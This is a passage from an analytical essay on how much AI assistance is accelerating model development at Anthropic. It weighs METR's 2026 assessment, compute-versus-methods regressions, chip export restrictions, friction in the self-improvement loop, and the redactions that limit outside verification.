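| 5 times as fast | Unchanged | Unchanged | 1.26 |
| Instantaneous | Unchanged | Unchanged | 1.35 |
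| Instantaneous | 1.5 times as fast | Unchanged | 1.90 |
| Instantaneous | 3 times as fast | Unchanged | 3.19 |

Every row is consistent with the published index and is calculated on two assumptions: the percentages refer to the time the work would have taken without AI, and no task can start until the one before it is finished. A share of today's tasks could be quite different, since some of those tasks are done only because AI made them easy. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to a class of errors at Anthropic. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but the company counts this among the work that nobody would otherwise have done, so Claude didn't save Anthropic four years of engineering.

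The eightfold rise in code has the same weakness, and Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can increase the amount of code only up to a limit. For example, if engineers used to spend half their time on other work and each project needs a fixed amount of code, even instantaneous coding could only double their output. An eightfold rise is far above this limit, so either the other work also became faster, or coding used to take at least seven-eighths of the time, or engineers now produce a lot of code that they would once have thought not worth writing. Kwa says some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

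### METR's measurement of the pace

A more direct approach is to measure whether the models themselves are improving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) does this with the company's internal data. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying test results for released and unreleased models, staffing, surveys and the computing power used for training, and interviewed about 15 employees.

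METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration were closer to 1.3 or 3. The estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and Lorica notes that it falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included.

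METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. That is 80% of the increase in pace, not of all progress. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2, AI contributes 0.8 of the present pace, so removing it would slow progress by 40%. The loss would be 18% if the pace had risen to 1.3, and 53% if it had risen to 3.

The same arithmetic helps reconcile METR's result with Anthropic's. The company's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a technical report from September 2026, found no sustained doubling of pace attributable to AI. Mowshowitz gives its estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one, which is still less than a doubling.

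METR heard that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with few fully autonomous contributions so far, so a loss of 40% without AI doesn't mean that AI could produce 40% of the progress by itself. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who also understands METR to have concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Anthropic is therefore well short of the crossover, judged by what the AI could do alone.

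### Computing power and shared methods

The other 60% of the pace includes the work of Anthropic's staff and everything the company gets from outside. No study separates these for Anthropic, but Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate similar factors across the industry. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and the computing power used to train them. They then fitted this equation:

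ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(c) + period effect + company effect + remainder

Here y is a model's score as a fraction and c is the computing power used to train it. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which makes gains near the top of the scale comparable with gains in the middle. The period effect is how much better models became with the same computing power, on average across all developers. The company effect is how much better one developer's models are than small developers' models from the same period with the same computing power. The remainder is specific to each model.

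A tenfold increase in computing power adds 0.79 to the log-odds. Between the first and last periods, shared progress added 0.69, as much as multiplying computing power by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5.

The best model in the study's first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, and the best in its last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with 84.6%. The difference between them breaks down as follows:

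| Source of the difference | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training computing power | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| OpenAI's methods compared with Meta's | +0.3 |
| Features of the individual models | −1.3 |
| Total (from unrounded figures) | +2.5 |

Computing power alone would have raised Llama 2's score from 30% to 89%, and shared progress alone to 47%. Overall, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to computing power. The comparison exaggerates how quickly the frontier moved, because GPT-4 was already available in 2023 and was much stronger than Llama 2. OpenAI also doesn't publish the computing power of GPT-4.5, so that figure is an outsider's estimate. But the main result was similar when the researchers left out all models with such estimates.

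Company methods explain 14% of the differences in performance across all 809 models, and up to 34% in some smaller groups. Shared progress explains only 3% to 10%. These percentages come from the Shapley method, which averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors can be added, and they describe variation between models. Nearly everyone had access to shared progress, so it explains little of that variation, even though it was worth 7.5 times the computing power. Lewontin found the same problem with dividing height between genes and environment.

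Company methods matter more for small models. Among large developers, the computing power needed to reach a modest score fell by a factor of 50, and company methods and shared progress contributed about equally to that fall. But the evidence about the leading companies' own methods is weak, because neither OpenAI's company effect (0.81, standard error 0.69) nor Anthropic's (0.74, standard error 0.66) differs reliably from zero.

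The categories don't match Bostrom's exactly. Growth in computing power comes partly from better chips, which are O_world, and partly from larger budgets that bought more of them. Shared progress includes improvements that several companies found independently, some of which an isolated company might also have found. The company effect can include what a company learned from outsiders, since the researchers list "teacher models" (existing models that help to train a new one) among the effect's possible sources.

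The study also excludes reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and have become much more important since. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power didn't cause Anthropic's recent acceleration. But that finding covers only the acceleration, so growth in computing power could still be responsible for much of the underlying pace of progress. A company that stopped receiving chips would lose that growth.

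### Data, recruits and rivals

AI companies buy expert answers, ratings and practice tasks from specialist firms, and they learn from how customers use their products. The purchases count towards O_world or O_project depending on who directs the work. METR saw no sign that a shortage of data would seriously hold Anthropic back within 12 months, but Anthropic can still buy more data.

An AI company also draws on the outside world when it hires. Junior technical positions have become a smaller share of Anthropic's hiring, and Wilmers and colleagues found that its hiring managers increasingly favour autonomy and judgement over technical knowledge and the ability to carry out a plan. Anthropic thinks people are still better than Claude at judging which problems matter and which results to trust. If so, automation may reduce how many recruits the company needs while making each of them harder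 to replace.

Published research probably contributes less from month to month than over a decade. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. A company that cut itself off just after one of these ideas appeared might not miss outside research for some time, but it would if progress later stalled for lack of a new architecture, which Anthropic considers possible.

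Companies can also learn from each other's products, for example through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. They can also study open-weight models, which anyone can download, whereas closed models are available only through their makers' services. Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2026), reports that the best closed model was 3.3% ahead of the best open one in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024. Methods evidently spread well enough to keep the two close, although some developers of open models may have made the same discoveries independently. The widening gap suggests that the leaders keep some methods secret or have more computing power.

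These figures are better evidence of how much followers gain than of how much a leader does. A leader has fewer models better than its own to copy, so distillation helps it less. We have indirect evidence that the leaders think their knowledge would be valuable to others. Anthropic described the material it removed from METR's assessment as confidential information that could speed up other developers. If Anthropic is right, it would presumably learn something from its rivals' secrets too, and every company that keeps such secrets reduces O_world for the rest.

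### The restrictions on chips for China

No one has isolated a leading AI company as an experiment, but the United States has restricted one outside input for Chinese companies. Since October 2022 it has limited exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, under rules that have changed several times. Chinese developers can still read foreign papers, download open-weight models and hire people. They also had chips from before the restrictions and could buy less powerful ones, use chips made in China or rent computers abroad.

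Chinese companies have stayed fairly close to the American companies on at least one measure. In Arena, people vote for the better of two models' answers, and the votes produce ratings like those of chess players. In March 2026, Stanford HAI recorded ratings of 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,449 for Alibaba and 1,424 for DeepSeek. By the usual chess formula, people would prefer Anthropic's answer to Alibaba's about 58% of the time and to DeepSeek's about 61% of the time.

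Votes on everyday answers may not reveal larger differences on difficult work, such as long programming tasks. Some restricted chips also got through to Chinese companies, which could still learn from better-supplied rivals. The case therefore shows that a company can keep progressing with fewer chips while the rest of the world still helps it, but not that it would do as well if all outside supplies and help stopped at once.

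Data from Mertens and colleagues give little support, up to March 2025, to the view that a shortage makes developers more inventive. They estimate that DeepSeek used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did. Their coefficients imply a factor of about 7 for Alibaba's Qwen models and about 6 for Google's. These estimates leave out reasoning models, including the one that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025, so they may miss some of DeepSeek's best work.

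### Will the company's own loop become stronger?

Nathan Lambert argues in *Lossy self-improvement* that friction will keep the self-improvement loop inside AI companies weak. Some friction is already visible at Anthropic, where human review became a new bottleneck as Claude produced more code. Employees also have far more new ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produce. More agents would not help much if nobody had time to use their results.

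Judgement may be harder to automate than execution. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. It preferred the best model's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher did badly. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

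Anthropic replies that the loop can strengthen even if Claude lacks good judgement. If researchers spend most of the day choosing directions while Claude does everything else, each can direct far more work. The company also expects AI to remove some of the friction. An automated reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code, and in a retrospective test it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, although another copy of Claude judges success.

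In one safety research project, AI agents had to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size production models. Recent self-improving systems also do best when somebody else supplies a clear measure of success.

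METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the following 12 months. However, its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it isn't confident in the result. The companies' case also needs evidence that the pace of progress keeps rising, and one year of data is a short record for that. If AI has doubled the pace and the pace then stays there, the models improve faster but the loop isn't getting any stronger.

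A company could come to depend more on outside suppliers of computing power as its AI does more of the work of building better AI. Anthropic expects that if AI could build its successors without people, the speed of progress would depend entirely on the supply of computing power and on how quickly the AI found ways to use it more efficiently. The chip industry might then contribute a small share of the total effort and still limit what the AI could do.

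### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have METR's conclusions but only a partial account of the reasons for them. METR was allowed to disclose the removals. McCandlish accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but he thinks publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would help others go faster and so increase the risks.

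The removed evidence matters because public statements can differ in emphasis from private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. In the private version, Anthropic added that a factor of 2 overall seemed plausible, though it considered its central estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures. That fits the public statement, but few readers would have guessed that the figure was so close to 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated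 research.

The staff surveys are hard to interpret even with full access. METR (2026), in an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, objected to the survey's small sample and to the coarseness and framing of its questions. In METR's own research, developers have overestimated how much AI helps them. If employees were 12 times as productive and their productivity were all that mattered, Anthropic's progress should have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Either the employees are overestimating, or most of their extra output does little to improve the models, or something else, such as computing power, is limiting progress.

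Outsiders know even less about what enters the company. They can't see which of its methods began in a published paper, which came with a new employee and which its staff or Claude discovered. The staff may not know either, because people often forget where an idea came from. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give several outside organisations access comparable to an employee's. Those evaluators could record where the methods behind each new model came from, which would give a first rough measure of O_world for a real company.
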